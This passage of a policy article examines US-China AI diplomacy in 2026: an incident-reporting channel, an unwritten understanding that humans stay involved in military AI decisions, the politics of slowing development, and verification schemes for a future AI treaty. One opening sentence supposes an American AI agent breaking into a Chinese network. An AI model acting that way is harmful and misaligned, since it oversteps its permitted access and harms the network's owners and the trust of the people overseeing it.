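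Even a working channel would provide only what each side chose to report. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese engineers could compare the American warning with their own records. They couldn't do this for an accident that stayed inside an American data centre. A series of accurate warnings about incidents they could check might make them more willing to believe warnings about incidents they couldn't. But the warnings would also reveal information about American AI capabilities.

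On November 10, Bessent described what he expected from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He did not commit to slowing AI development, and he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

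Exchanging test methods is a much smaller step than exchanging results or letting the other side run the tests, but it could help prepare for verification. For example, American and Chinese scientists could run the same dangerous-capability test on a model that anyone can download and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could find out why before an agreement depended on the test.

### An unwritten understanding about military AI

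After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start a major military operation by itself (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

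The Chinese account is broader. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent described but does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House said that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

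Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after two seconds is "involved" in the decision, but perhaps not in a useful way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. To check for this, an inspector would need to see how armed forces make decisions in a crisis, which is one of the things a state would be least willing to show a rival.

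As the two governments and the press have described them, the dialogue, the incident channel and the military understanding include no verification and depend on what each government tells the other.

### Does either government want to slow down?

Leading figures from the major AI developers had asked for more in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the US government to support tools that would make it possible to develop AI at a deliberate pace. Governments could develop such tools before deciding whether to use them, so an administration that opposed a slowdown today could still fund the research. This is close to the preparation Baker recommends.

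Trump has rejected a slowdown on behalf of both the United States and China. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reported that he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said people had to watch the technology carefully.

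China has been more favourable to international rules. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI. The ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting the two countries to cooperate against misuse and not guard against each other. But he did not propose a slower pace of AI development there, so the published Chinese statements from the summits give developers no reason to expect one.

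Both countries were also competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. China was considering retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

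Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, doubts that the current relationship can support much more than the September agreement. VOA reported his view that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's position may see a pause as a way to keep it in second place, and the leader may worry that its rival will use the pause to catch up in secret. Verification could ease the leader's worry but would not give the follower a reason to accept second place.

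McGuire nonetheless thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when relations are bad, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The Cold War partly supports both views. In June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and another 25 years passed before their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Better communication accompanied an early agreement on tests that each side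 could observe from outside, but it did not quickly give either side access to the other's test sites.

### What a verified agreement would open

Proposals for a verified AI agreement would require far more access than the September texts do. Two of the most detailed are the draft treaty against superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the scheme that Harack and colleagues proposed at Oxford.

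| What states would open | MIRI's draft treaty | Oxford's main scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Several years of sales records, and every site with the equivalent of 16 H100s or more | Data centres covered by the agreement, possibly including secret military ones |
| Activity inside data centres | Monitoring of training, with low limits on its size | Evidence from specially built hardware |
| Models and code | Whatever inspectors need to confirm that the work is allowed | Material loaded into a separate data centre that both sides have inspected |
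| Who sees the evidence | The United States and China receive everything the technical body learns | The other side receives only the agreed results |
| Main obstacle | States have to accept a great deal of exposure | Engineers have to build and secure the equipment |

The draft treaty relies more on people and records. Its registry and physical inspections would resemble chemical weapons inspections but reveal more, because the rival government would see the unfiltered evidence. The treaty would also restrict some research, so inspectors would need to question scientists as well as count chips. Verifying the research restrictions would face many of the difficulties that defeated the biological weapons protocol.

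The Oxford scheme would expose less to the rival than MIRI's registry and inspections, but its hardware would take years longer to prepare. A government that expects dangerous AI within two years might prefer MIRI's approach despite the exposure. A government that expects more time, or fears espionage more than an uncontrolled AI system, has reason to wait for better hardware.

The governments could start with inspectors and replace some of them with technology as it improved. They might begin with the largest civilian data centres, where a rival would learn less about military secrets, and run a joint experiment on an openly available model. This would show whether their inspectors could agree on what they had measured, but it would not detect a hidden project.

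Export controls would make even a chip registry difficult to start. China would have to declare its smuggled chips, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers. If China left those chips out, its first declaration under the agreement would be false. The United States might therefore have to promise not to use the registry to enforce its export laws.
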